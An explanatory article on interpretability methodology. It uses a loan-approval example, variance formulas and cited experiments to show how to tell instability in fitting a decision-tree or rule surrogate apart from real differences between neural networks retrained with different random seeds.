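# Separating surrogate-fitting variance from seed-to-seed differences between neural networks

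## What are surrogate-fitting variance and seed-to-seed variance?

A surrogate is a simple model, most often a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, that an analyst fits to the outputs of a trained neural network to get a readable description of it. Surrogates can be unstable. If the analyst retrains the network with another random seed and fits a new tree, the new tree may look quite different from the old one. Part of the change can come from surrogate-fitting variance, which is the variation between trees fitted to the same network. The rest comes from seed-to-seed variance, or network variance, which is the real variation between networks trained by the same procedure with different seeds.

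Suppose a lender trains a neural network twice on the same past loans to approve or refuse applications, changing only the seed, and the two networks do equally well on held-out loans. The lender then fits a decision tree to each network. The tree for network 1 splits first on income, and the tree for network 2 splits first on debt. Network 2 may treat applicants differently, or it may reach its decisions in a different way. But the lender might also have seen the same difference between two trees fitted to network 1.

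Companies routinely face this problem when they retrain their models. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) cites a system for predicting hospital readmissions that its users had learned to trust for elderly patients. An update raised the system's overall accuracy but introduced new errors for those patients. Since overall accuracy didn't reveal the new errors, there is good reason to compare surrogates before and after an update, but the comparison is only useful if a change in the surrogate reflects a change in the model.

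### Networks, trees and pseudo-samples

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which transforms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on known examples, usually taken in random order. The network seed is the number that fixes these random choices. In a chapter on neural networks in survival analysis, Ripley and Ripley warn that most such fitting problems have many local optima, which are sets of weights that no small adjustment improves. Different starting weights therefore lead to different predictions, and Ripley and Ripley write that the differences are sometimes small, "but by no means always". Networks with equal accuracy on held-out data can still differ in their predictions, which researchers call underspecification.

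A decision tree is much easier to read. Each internal node tests one input (is income above 40,000?) and sends each case down one of two branches, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the class. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) explain in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* that every path from top to bottom amounts to an if-then rule. The usual algorithms grow the tree from the root at the top, trying many inputs and thresholds at each node and keeping the split that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, which equals $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$ for a group in which the network approves a share $p$ of the applicants. It is 0 when the network makes the same decision for everyone in the group and 0.5 when it approves exactly half.

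To fit a tree to a network, the analyst needs inputs and the network's outputs on them, but not the true outcomes. TREPAN, an early method introduced in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries the network and builds a tree from its outputs. Since a network will label any input, the analyst can generate as many inputs as the budget allows. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) draws them from a smoothed estimate of the real inputs' distribution, and calls the generated inputs together with the network's outputs a pseudo-sample.

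Suppose the lender's pseudo-sample has 200 applicants, of whom network 1 approves 100. A split on income puts 100 applicants on each side, with 80 approvals on one side and 20 on the other, so the Gini index is 0.32 in both groups. A split on debt gives 79 and 21, and an index of about 0.33. Income has the slightly lower index, so it becomes the root split. But chance typically moves a count like 80 out of 100 by about four from one sample to the next, so a fresh pseudo-sample would often put debt at the root even though the network has not changed. That would also change the rest of the tree, because every later split works on the groups that the root created.

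The standard measure of how well a surrogate imitates its network is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes it as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\},$$

where $X$ is the test set, $f_R$ the function that the extracted rules implement and $f_N$ the network's function. Accuracy has the same form with the true answer in place of $f_N(x)$. The two can pull apart: where the network is wrong, a surrogate that copies the error gains fidelity and loses accuracy.

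### One pipeline, two seeds

The whole procedure fits in one line:

$$T = A(f_s, r)$$

Here $f_s$ is the network trained with network seed $s$, $A$ is the algorithm that fits the surrogate, and $T$ is the resulting tree. The fitting seed $r$ fixes the pseudo-sample and any random steps inside $A$. Refitting means changing $r$ while keeping $f_s$, and retraining means changing $s$.

The lender retrained once and fitted one tree each time. It has $A(f_1, r_1)$, with income at the root, and $A(f_2, r_2)$, with debt at the root, so both seeds changed between the two trees. It doesn't have a tree such as $A(f_1, r_2)$, fitted to the old network on the new random draw. If that tree also starts with debt, the new draw was enough to produce the switch. If it starts with income, the change of network becomes a more likely cause, although one extra tree is weak evidence when income and debt are as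 close as 80 to 79 at the root.

Variance is defined for numbers, so the analyst must first choose a numerical property of the tree, such as its number of leaves, its output for a particular applicant, or a variable that is 1 if the root tests income and 0 if it does not. Surrogate-fitting variance is the variance of that property across refits to one fixed network. Network variance is the variance of the property's average over refits, taken across network seeds. If the fitting seeds are drawn independently of the networks, the total variance is the network variance plus the surrogate-fitting variance averaged over networks.

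Suppose the lender fits 100 trees to each network, and the first split is on income in 55 of the trees for network 1 and 52 of those for network 2. The variance within each network is then close to 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no property, and an income tree followed by a debt tree is no more surprising than heads followed by tails. If the counts were 98 and 3 instead, refitting would hardly matter, and the networks would clearly differ in something that the trees pick up. Two networks are still far too few to estimate the variance across seeds. How much refitting matters also depends on the property measured. The first split may change in about half of the refits while the tree's output for a given applicant hardly changes.

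Some analysts generate no new inputs. Schaaf and colleagues, for example, fit their trees on the network's own training inputs, relabelled with the network's outputs. If the inputs are fixed and the algorithm has no random steps, every refit returns the same tree, so the measured surrogate-fitting variance is zero. But income and debt are still nearly tied as candidates for the split. A retrained network that treats two or three applicants differently could change which one the tree uses, and the whole change in the tree would then count as network variance, even if the networks barely differ.

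The lender's debt tree may be the result of fitting noise, with candidate splits scoring so closely that another pseudo-sample would have reversed their order. This is more likely when inputs are correlated, as income and debt may well be among borrowers. Nair and colleagues note that even on the same training data, rules that use different but strongly correlated variables can have similar fidelity. The models they explained in their experiments were logistic regression and tree ensembles, but the warning concerns how the rules are fitted and should also apply to networks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many published surrogates have this weakness, and that what people learn from them may depend more on the particular pseudo-sample than on the underlying model.

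The debt tree may also have appeared because network 2 learned a different function from network 1. Network 2 would then approve some applicants whom network 1 refuses. The share of applicants on whom the two networks differ is their disagreement rate. Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different applicants.

Or the mechanism may have changed, meaning the internal computation by which the network gets from an application to an answer. One network might compare debt with income inside a single unit while another handles them in separate units and combines the results later, and both could give the same answer to every applicant. This is what people mean when they say that a network "now relies on debt", and it is the hardest interpretation to support with a tree. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*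 (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) separates pedagogical methods, which treat the network as a black box, from decompositional ones, which extract rules from individual units and then combine them. The lender's trees are pedagogical, so a change of mechanism can affect them only through the network's outputs. If the lender's two networks gave identical outputs on the whole pseudo-sample, $A$ would return the same tree for the same $r$, even if their mechanisms differed.

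All three may of course be true at once.

### The consistency criterion

Work on extracting rules from neural networks goes back to the late 1980s, and its vocabulary mixed the two sources of variation early on. In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, set out four measures of rule quality: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Nine years later Zhou still described these as the field's prevailing framework. By his account, rules are consistent if those "extracted under different training sessions" give the same classifications of test examples. Schaaf and colleagues turn this into a formula:

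$$\text{Consistency} = \text{Prob}\{f_{DT_1} = \ldots = f_{DT_S} \mid \mathcal{T}\}$$

Here $f_{DT_i}$ is the function of the tree extracted in training session $i$, $S$ is the number of sessions and $\mathcal{T}$ is the test set. The result is the share of test examples on which all $S$ trees agree.

Each training session yields a new network and a new tree, so the formula compares $A(f_1, r_1)$ with $A(f_2, r_2)$ and so on, as the lender did. A low score may mean that the extraction is erratic, or that it is faithful and the networks differ. In the second case, the surrogates can become more consistent only by becoming less faithful. If two networks disagree on 6% of the test applicants, two perfect surrogates must disagree on the same 6%, so they score 94%, while a worthless surrogate that approves everybody scores 100%.

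The formula also compares the trees' classifications and ignores their structure, so the lender's income tree and debt tree could count as perfectly consistent. Two trees can agree on every test example and still disagree on kinds of applicants missing from the test set. Adding a session can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so a score from five sessions is not comparable with one from twenty.

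*A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, a later book chapter by Andrews, Tickle and Diederich, defines consistency differently from their survey. It calls an algorithm consistent if different runs "on the same trained ANN" (artificial neural network) and test set generate the same rule set. This definition keeps the network fixed, so it covers only refits, and it requires the rules themselves to match, whereas the earlier one required only matching classifications. By this definition, the lender has no evidence about consistency, because it never refitted a tree to either network.

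The narrower definition did not become standard. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, reviewing 89 papers, still define consistency across "different network training sessions", and *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* also refers to different training sessions. Others use the word more broadly. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which presents a new extraction method, reports that rules from an older one, ECLAIRE, reached 99.5% accuracy in one fold of a cross-validation and about 65% in another, and calls this inconsistency. Cross-validation trains and tests on a different portion of the data in each fold, so the training data, the network, the rules and the test examples all changed together. A gap of more than thirty points surely matters to anyone who wants to use ECLAIRE, but we can't tell from it which of the four changes was responsible. *Checking extracted rules in Neural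 Networks* (2025) instead calls a set of rules consistent if at least one network could obey all of them.

Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007), in *Inconsistency*, call consistency an overvalued criterion. They were defending extraction by evolutionary algorithms, which search for good rules by random variation and selection and so tend to return something different on every run. In one experiment they showed that it is normally possible to extract several different rule sets from the same opaque model, all with high and similar accuracy, and they questioned why any one of these should count as superior. In another they combined many extracted trees to estimate probabilities, which works only because the trees differ. The opaque models were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, but the rule sets in the first experiment came from one fixed model, so the differences among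 them arose in the extraction.

Whether this is a good defence depends on what the rules are for. Zhou distinguishes rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is a tool for obtaining accurate and readable rules, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, where the aim is to understand the network. When the network is only a tool, Johansson and colleagues have a strong case that several accurate rule sets are better than one. When the aim is to understand the network, equal accuracy is irrelevant, because it measures agreement with the true answers rather than how closely each rule set follows the network. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction for trees. If a lender replaces its network with the debt tree, it can truthfully tell a refused applicant that debt was tested first, even if debt ended up at the root by chance. But if it keeps the network and uses the tree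 to explain the network's reasoning, it needs a tree that would come out the same if it were fitted again.

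## How much does a surrogate change when the network stays the same?

The lender can test its income tree by refitting it to network 1. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the labels contain no noise. The tree can still change because a simple surrogate can't match the network everywhere, and the best fit depends on which inputs the analyst happened to draw. Some fitting algorithms also make random choices, and some networks give random outputs.

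### Misfit and random inputs

A straight line shows the effect more simply than a tree. Suppose the lender's network turns an applicant's income $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into a score of $x^2$. The lender draws incomes uniformly at random and fits a line to the scores by least squares. With unlimited inputs, the line has a slope of 1. But the curve is nearly flat at low incomes and steep at high ones, so a pseudo-sample with more high incomes than usual tends to give a steeper line. With 100 inputs, the slope is typically off by about 0.03, even though every label is exact.

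Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, call this variation a "conspiracy" between nonlinearity and random inputs. They draw two sets of five points from the same curve, fit a line to each set, and get two different lines. When the points come from a straight line instead, both fits are the same. The paper is about regression on ordinary data, but its special case of noise-free responses covers a surrogate fitted to a deterministic network.

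The variance follows in a few steps. Let $x$ now be the vector of inputs, with a constant 1 added for the intercept, and let $f(x)$ be the network's output. Write $S = E[xx']$. The best coefficients over the whole input distribution are $\beta = S^{-1}E[x f(x)]$, and the misfit is what they leave unexplained, $r(x) = f(x) - x'\beta$. By the definition of $\beta$, $E[x\,r(x)] = 0$. A fit to $n$ random inputs gives

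$$b = \beta + \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i'\Big)^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\, r(x_i).$$

For large $n$ the matrix in brackets is close to $S$. The other factor is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so its variance is $E[r(x)^2xx']/n$. Therefore

$$\text{Var}(b) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, S^{-1}\, E[r(x)^2\, x x']\, S^{-1}.$$

In the income example, the variance of the slope is about $0.105/n$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.032 at $n = 100$ and 0.0032 at $n = 10{,}000$. If the surrogate reproduces the network exactly, $r(x)$ is zero everywhere and so is the variance. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), shows that misfit and random inputs together also create sampling variability in parametric regressions other than linear ones, whether or not the responses are noisy.

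A narrower range of inputs usually means less misfit. If the lender fits its line to only half the income range, the variance of the slope falls to a quarter for the same $n$. This helps local surrogates, which approximate a model only near one input, but they can still vary between refits. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures their stability by refitting the explanation to several random sets of inputs generated around the same case. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) treats sensitivity to the sampling procedure as a separate diagnostic from fidelity, because a surrogate can agree well with the model on average and still be sensitive to sampling.

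Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, prove a version of the zero-variance result. They call the original model the teacher and the fitted copy the student. Their teacher is a linear regression with coefficients $\theta$, and they create new training sets by drawing rows at random, with replacement, from the data the teacher has labelled (bootstrapping). Every label equals $x'\theta$, so least squares returns $\theta$ from any resample with enough distinct rows to determine a fit. The students are therefore identical, and this result is exact rather than a large-sample approximation.

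The next experiment used the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records of house prices, with 1,000 students fitted at each of a range of resample sizes. The linear students did not vary, as the theorem requires. The small neural networks did vary, although they all started from the same weights, and the spread shrank as the resamples grew. Even a student that could in principle copy its teacher may fail to do so in training, and the remaining misfit can then differ between resamples. A readable surrogate will almost inevitably have some misfit, because one that matched a complex network exactly would usually be too large to read.

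### Close contests between splits

A small sampling error moves the slope of a linear surrogate only slightly, but it can change which variable a tree surrogate splits on at the root. Suppose that with unlimited inputs, splitting on income would reduce the Gini index by 0.002 more than splitting on debt. In a finite pseudo-sample, the measured difference behaves like an average over $n$ inputs. If the standard deviation per input is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. At $n = 1{,}000$ this is 0.0032, which is larger than the true difference, and the tree splits on debt first in about 26% of refits. At $n = 10{,}000$ it is 0.001, and the tree splits on debt first in about 2%.

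Two refits disagree when exactly one of them picks debt. If $p$ is the chance that a refit picks debt, the probability of disagreement is $2p(1-p)$, or about 39% at 1,000 inputs and 4% at 10,000. A gap half as wide needs four times as many inputs for the same reliability.

The approximation trees of Zhou and colleagues use this calculation to decide how large a sample each split needs. At each node, the algorithm draws a pseudo-sample, finds the best split, and estimates the probability that each rival would beat it on a new pseudo-sample of the same size. Both samples contain error, so the variance doubles. If the lender measured a gap of 0.002 with 1,000 inputs, the estimated probability of a reversal would be about 33%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 8,200 inputs. With several rivals, the algorithm adds up their probabilities. Since nearly tied splits could require an enormous sample,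 the analyst sets a cap, and when the algorithm reaches it, it uses the split that scores best on the current sample.

Zhou and colleagues tested the procedure on a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. They trained the forest on 1,000 simulated cases, kept it fixed, and fitted 100 five-layer approximation trees to it at each of three caps on the number of pseudo-samples per node ($10^4$, $10^5$ and $10^6$). The trees became much more alike as the cap rose, and at $10^6$ they all had the same structure. Their agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and hardly depended on the cap, so an analyst who checked only fidelity would have seen little difference between the unstable trees and the stable ones. The simulated data were unusually favourable, because Zhou and colleagues had deliberately given them an almost tree-like structure.

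Real data gave less tidy results. For each of eight datasets, Zhou and colleagues fitted 100 approximation trees to one fixed forest, now with a cap of 500,000 generated points per node. They also fitted 100 baseline trees to the same forest, each grown from a single pseudo-sample nine times the size of the training set. The baseline produced between 70 and 100 distinct structures per dataset, and on five datasets all 100 of its trees had different structures. The approximation trees produced between 4 and 41. On a depression questionnaire with 836 patients and 88 questions, 86 of the 100 approximation trees shared one structure, but some splits needed around 500,000 generated patients.

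The baseline looks especially bad partly because few inputs reach the lower nodes of its trees. For the questionnaire it had 4,500 inputs at the root, and after four even splits fewer than 300 would remain in each node. Counting distinct structures is also a strict measure, since a difference in one variable or threshold anywhere in the tree makes a new structure. A full six-layer tree has 31 splits. If each split came out the same 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole tree would repeat only about 20% of the time. Finding out which variable comes first, which may be all a lender wants, is much easier than reproducing the entire tree.

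These experiments used forests rather than neural networks. The procedure needs only a model's outputs, so it would work the same way on a network. But the number of pseudo-samples needed depends on how close the contests are, so the figures for forests may not apply to networks.

### Rule lists and formulas

The split test works only for trees that grow one split at a time. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare whole surrogates instead. Their method generates many candidates, groups those with the same structure, and keeps the candidate in each group that best matches the model. It then applies the same kind of test to the differences in average loss between the remaining candidates, and draws a larger pseudo-sample if a different structure would be chosen too often. They aim to control what they call "Monte Carlo variability", and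 leave aside uncertainty about the original model, which they treat as separate.

They tried three kinds of surrogate on two medical datasets, again with a fixed random forest and 100 repetitions. A falling rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the estimated risk decreases from one rule to the next. Symbolic regression searches for a formula, here with an evolutionary algorithm. Each surrogate used 1,000 pseudo-samples without the test and up to 100,000 with it. The table gives the share of repetitions that produced the most common structure.

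| Surrogate | Data | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Mammographic mass | 44% | 100% |
| Decision tree | Breast cancer | 11% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | Mammographic mass | 21% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | Breast cancer | 33% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression | Mammographic mass | 66% | 83% |
| Symbolic regression | Breast cancer | 48% | 95% |

Two trees count as the same here if they use the same variables in the same positions, even if the thresholds differ, so this criterion is more lenient than the one used for approximation trees. The improvement is still large for all three kinds of surrogate. On the mammography data, the rule list produced 94% of the time with the test was produced only 19% of the time without it, just behind two other lists at 21% and 20%. Without the test, an analyst who refitted many times on small pseudo-samples and kept the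 most frequent list could easily have kept a different one.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker also ran approximation trees on the breast cancer data, and the most common structure appeared in only 14% of repetitions. The figure was 69% in the original experiments, which used deeper trees. The later experiment also used a lower cap, a different forest and a different way of generating inputs, any of which could have contributed to the difference. A stability figure describes a whole set-up and should not be quoted as a property of the method.

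### Randomness in the algorithm and in the network

An algorithm with random steps, such as the evolutionary search in symbolic regression, can return different surrogates even on a fixed pseudo-sample. That search needed a population of at least 10,000 formulas before the test worked well, whereas ten candidates were almost enough for trees. Exact solvers avoid this kind of search. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that existing solvers for optimal trees and rule lists could fit surrogates if the analyst replaced the true labels with the model's outputs. But the surrogate would be optimal for the pseudo-sample it was fitted to, and another pseudo-sample could have a different optimum.

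The choice of algorithm also affects how much the surrogate varies. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms that build trees with a linear model in each leaf. In one simulation, all four explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs of a boosted tree ensemble. Over 100 runs, though, two of the algorithms, SLIM and GUIDE, produced trees with 8 to 17 leaves, while a third, MOB, produced trees with 11 to 15. The runs seem to have used new data and newly trained models, so these ranges probably include more than fitting variance. Still, they show that surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can differ in how much they vary between runs.

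When the surrogate is itself a neural network, its starting weights are another source of variation. Cui and Pei found that perturbing these weights barely affected small networks but affected language models much more. They trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, by fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions. With the answers fixed, even small changes to the starting weights made the copies differ substantially in how closely they resembled GPT-2. When the starting weights were also fixed, 20 copies were almost alike. None of these copies is a readable surrogate, so the experiment is weak evidence about trees, but it shows that a fixed set of labels doesn't guarantee a repeatable fit.

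More queries do not necessarily reduce this kind of variation. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), which tests methods for copying networks that operate on graphs, ran one method with ten seeds at each of five query budgets. Average fidelity stayed between 44% and 51% as the budget rose from 687 queries to 13,752. The copy predicted the same class for every input in three of the ten runs at the smallest budget and in six at the largest. If the target network was the same in all ten runs, this is fitting variance that persisted despite a twentyfold increase in queries.

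Some networks also give random outputs. A language model that samples its answers, for example, can answer the same question differently each time. In the linear case, if the output at $x$ has variance $\sigma^2(x)$, then $r(x)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$ replaces the squared misfit $r(x)^2$ in the formula, so even a surrogate that matched the network's average output perfectly would vary between refits. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) measures this noise in a language-model agent by replaying it 20 times in each of 1,998 situations and counting how often it repeats its recorded decision. The paper judges the surrogate against that rate, since a surrogate can hardly be expected to predict decisions that the agent does not repeat.

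An analyst can reduce the noise by querying each input $k$ times and averaging, which divides $\sigma^2(x)$ by $k$. Cui and Pei prove that the variance between linear students then falls in proportion to $1/k$, and on the housing data even two responses per input helped a great deal. But their theorem keeps the inputs fixed. If the analyst can afford $B$ queries in total and new inputs cost nothing, asking $k$ times at each input leaves only $B/k$ inputs, and the variance becomes

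$$\text{Var}(b) \approx \frac{1}{B}\, S^{-1} E\big[(k\,r(x)^2 + \sigma^2(x))\,xx'\big]\, S^{-1}.$$

This is smallest at $k = 1$. Where there is misfit, it's better to spend the queries on new inputs than on repeated questions.

The linear theory is less accurate for language models. When Cui and Pei raised GPT-2's sampling temperature, which makes its answers more random, the variance between copies with the same starting weights barely changed. They recommend using several answers per question to make such copies more stable. This did move the copies closer to the correct answers, but the variance between them rose slightly, from 0.015 with one answer per question to 0.017 with five. The better answers are a good reason to use the method, but these results don't show that it reduces fitting variance.

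### What a larger pseudo-sample removes

Fitting variance from the random choice of inputs goes away as the pseudo-sample grows, provided that one surrogate is strictly better than its rivals and the algorithm reliably finds it. Noise in the outputs averages out too. Lu and Lee (2022) prove in *Distillation Decision Tree* that a tree's split settles on the best variable and threshold if there is a unique best choice. They give the threshold's error as proportional to $1/n$ for a pseudo-sample of size $n$. That is plausible where the model's output jumps, because the nearest input is then about $1/n$ from the jump. It looks too optimistic for a smooth output, because the best threshold depends on the average outputs on either side, and estimates of those averages have errors of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

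More data doesn't break an exact tie between two splits. Suppose network 1 approves exactly those applicants who have a high income and low debt, half of all applicants have a high income, half have low debt, and the two are independent. Splitting on income first is exactly as good as splitting on debt first. Either tree reproduces the network perfectly after two splits, so the surrogate's outputs have no fitting variance, but the root is equally likely to be income or debt at any sample size. Lu and Lee call this oscillation and suggest refitting a split many times to detect it. The zero-variance result for exact surrogates therefore applies to the tree's outputs but not to its structure. Linear regression doesn't have this problem as long as the inputs determine a single set of coefficients.

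In practice, two candidate splits with very close scores are almost as bad as a tie, and deeper trees have more of these near-ties. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker allowed trees of depth 7 on the breast cancer data, their test no longer made the structures more stable, because it required more pseudo-samples than they could compute. The lender may have to use a shallow tree or report only the top few splits.

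A larger pseudo-sample also does not remove the surrogate's misfit. The line fitted to $x^2$ settles at a slope of 1, but a straight line still cannot match the curve. In the real-data experiments with approximation trees, the stabilised trees agreed with their forests about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the unstable ones.

The slope the surrogate settles on also depends on how the analyst generates inputs. If the lender's generator produced only incomes from the lower half of the range, the slope would settle at 0.5, and with only the upper half it would settle at 1.5. Both results would be repeatable, and both would describe the same network. If the lender rebuilds its generator from newer applications each time it retrains, the surrogate can change for that reason alone, however many pseudo-samples the lender draws. The lender should therefore use the same generator for the old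 and new networks.

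## How much do networks trained with different seeds differ?

Even with the same generator and fitting algorithm, the lender may get a different tree after retraining because the network has changed. The lender can check for this change without fitting a tree by giving both networks the same applicants and comparing their outputs.

### What a seed changes

A network seed controls the initial weights and the order of the training examples. It often also controls dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. When the training data are images, the seed often controls augmentation too, which randomly flips and crops them.

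Studies of seed variance differ in what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which trains models on images and text, the seed changed the initial weights and dropout, but every run went through the data in the same order, so the paper treats its standard deviations as a lower bound. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted an existing speech-recognition model and started every run from identical weights, so the seed could change only the data order and dropout.

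Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same network either. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested cuDNN, a widely used library for these calculations. Users cannot seed its random behaviour and can only switch it off, which slows the library by around 15%. In one test, the random behaviour changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

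Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one source of randomness at a time, training 100 networks for each, and measured how often pairs of networks disagreed. The networks were about 90% accurate.

| What varied between runs | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
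| Augmentation | 10.7% |
| cuDNN only | 10.5% |
| All sources | 10.7% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |

For the last row, they moved one weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, a change of less than a billionth in their example. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data and by more than 10 points after three. Both networks finished near 90% accuracy.

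The effects of the different sources of randomness are therefore not additive. Holding the data order fixed removes hardly any variation if the initial weights still differ. A lender that reuses its old seed may get a network that differs from the old one as much as a network with a new seed would, unless it also makes the hardware calculations repeatable. Linear models, however, ended with exactly the same predictions after the same tiny change. The instability appeared when Summers and Dinneen added a single hidden layer.

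Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment with another network in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. After long training, changing one weight by 0.1% gave a disagreement rate of 5.14%, against 5.19% for new seeds. After short training, the weight change had less effect than a new seed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other training noise and changed one of two identical copies at various points in training. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the copies to different solutions, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights. The effect faded quickly as the change was made later in training, and pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones. A lender that adapts an existing network can probably expect less variation than one that starts from random weights,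 although Kwok and colleagues found that stability varied greatly between tasks.

### Equal accuracy leaves room for disagreement

Suppose each of the lender's networks makes the wrong decision for 50 of 1,000 held-out applicants, an error rate of 5%. If they are wrong about the same 50 people, they agree about everybody. If they have no errors in common, they disagree about 100 people, or 10%. For a yes-or-no decision, with error rate $e$ for both networks and a share $c$ of applicants whom both get wrong, the disagreement rate is

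$$D = 2(e - c).$$

Even if the errors were statistically independent, $c$ would be only 0.25% and the networks would disagree about 9.5% of applicants.

Real networks tend to share more errors than that. Jiang and colleagues showed that, under one assumption, the average disagreement rate equals the average error rate, and Jordan gives a short proof. Suppose the lender retrains its network many times, and let $q$ be the share of networks that approve a particular applicant. Two networks picked at random disagree about this applicant with probability $2q(1-q)$. The assumption is that the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that among applicants whom 30% of the networks approve, 30% deserve a loan, and likewise for every other percentage. A random network then approves wrongly with probability $q(1-q)$ and refuses wrongly with probability $(1-q)q$, so its total probability of error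 is also $2q(1-q)$. Averaging over all applicants gives the result. For the lender, the disagreement rate would be 5%, and two networks would have 25 of their 50 errors each in common.

The prediction fits the CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen well, which had 10.0% error and 10.7% disagreement. It is less accurate for their networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Those networks had about 28% error and 21% disagreement. So the lender should measure the disagreement rate instead of inferring it from accuracy. This is easy because it requires only the two networks' answers, not the true outcomes.

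Comparing the networks' answers directly also requires no surrogate. If the networks give different answers for 60 of the 1,000 applicants, they compute different functions, and instability in tree fitting cannot have caused the disagreement. The only statistical uncertainty is about how well the 1,000 applicants represent the rest, which gives the 6% disagreement rate a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points.

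### Underspecification and how to test for it

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. Held-out performance gives no basis for choosing among them, so something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one is used.

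They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that affects every accurate model. Their example of such a flaw is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If ink helps to predict the label, training for accuracy favors using it, and retraining with another seed shouldn't help. Under underspecification, the training data don't determine which features a model relies on, so some retrained models may have a flaw that others lack.

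D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by retraining a network several times, changing only the seed, and confirming that all the networks have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary held-out data. They then run stress tests, which examine behaviour that this data does not cover. A stress test can compare accuracy across subgroups, use data from another source, or check whether the output changes when an input is altered in a way that should not matter. A lender, for example, might check accuracy for self-employed applicants, try applications from a new region, or change the time of day at which an application arrived. The last step is to ask how large the differences between the networks are, whether ordinary accuracy predicts them, and whether they are more than chance.

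The main image experiment used 50 networks trained on ImageNet. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two networks disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet pictures and 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of this gap comes from the choice of classes, since disagreement was 24.5% on the ImageNet classes that also appear in ObjectNet. ObjectNet is also much harder, and networks that make more errors have more room to disagree.

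D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, from scratch with five seeds and then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 resulting models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. In the stress test, each model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. For each model, they correlated the gap between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. A model's performance on the ordinary task poorly predicted how much it relied on gender.

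Their experiment with hospital records is closer to the lender's situation. When they altered the recorded times of day, two networks that differed only in their seed both changed many of their predictions of kidney injury, but mostly at different points in the patients' records. Two trees fitted to these networks could well differ because the networks themselves differ.

These results also matter for the choice of pseudo-sample. A generator that produces unusual combinations of income and debt may test the networks where they had little training data. The networks could then disagree more often on generated applicants than on real ones, and the trees would fit differences that seldom affect real applicants. The lender should measure the disagreement rate on both real and generated applicants.

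### More recent seed studies

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size that became unstable during training. Individual answers were less consistent. The authors used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, and found values of about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, this would mean choosing the same answer about 62% of the time. These are very small models by current standards, and more accurate ones would have less room to disagree.

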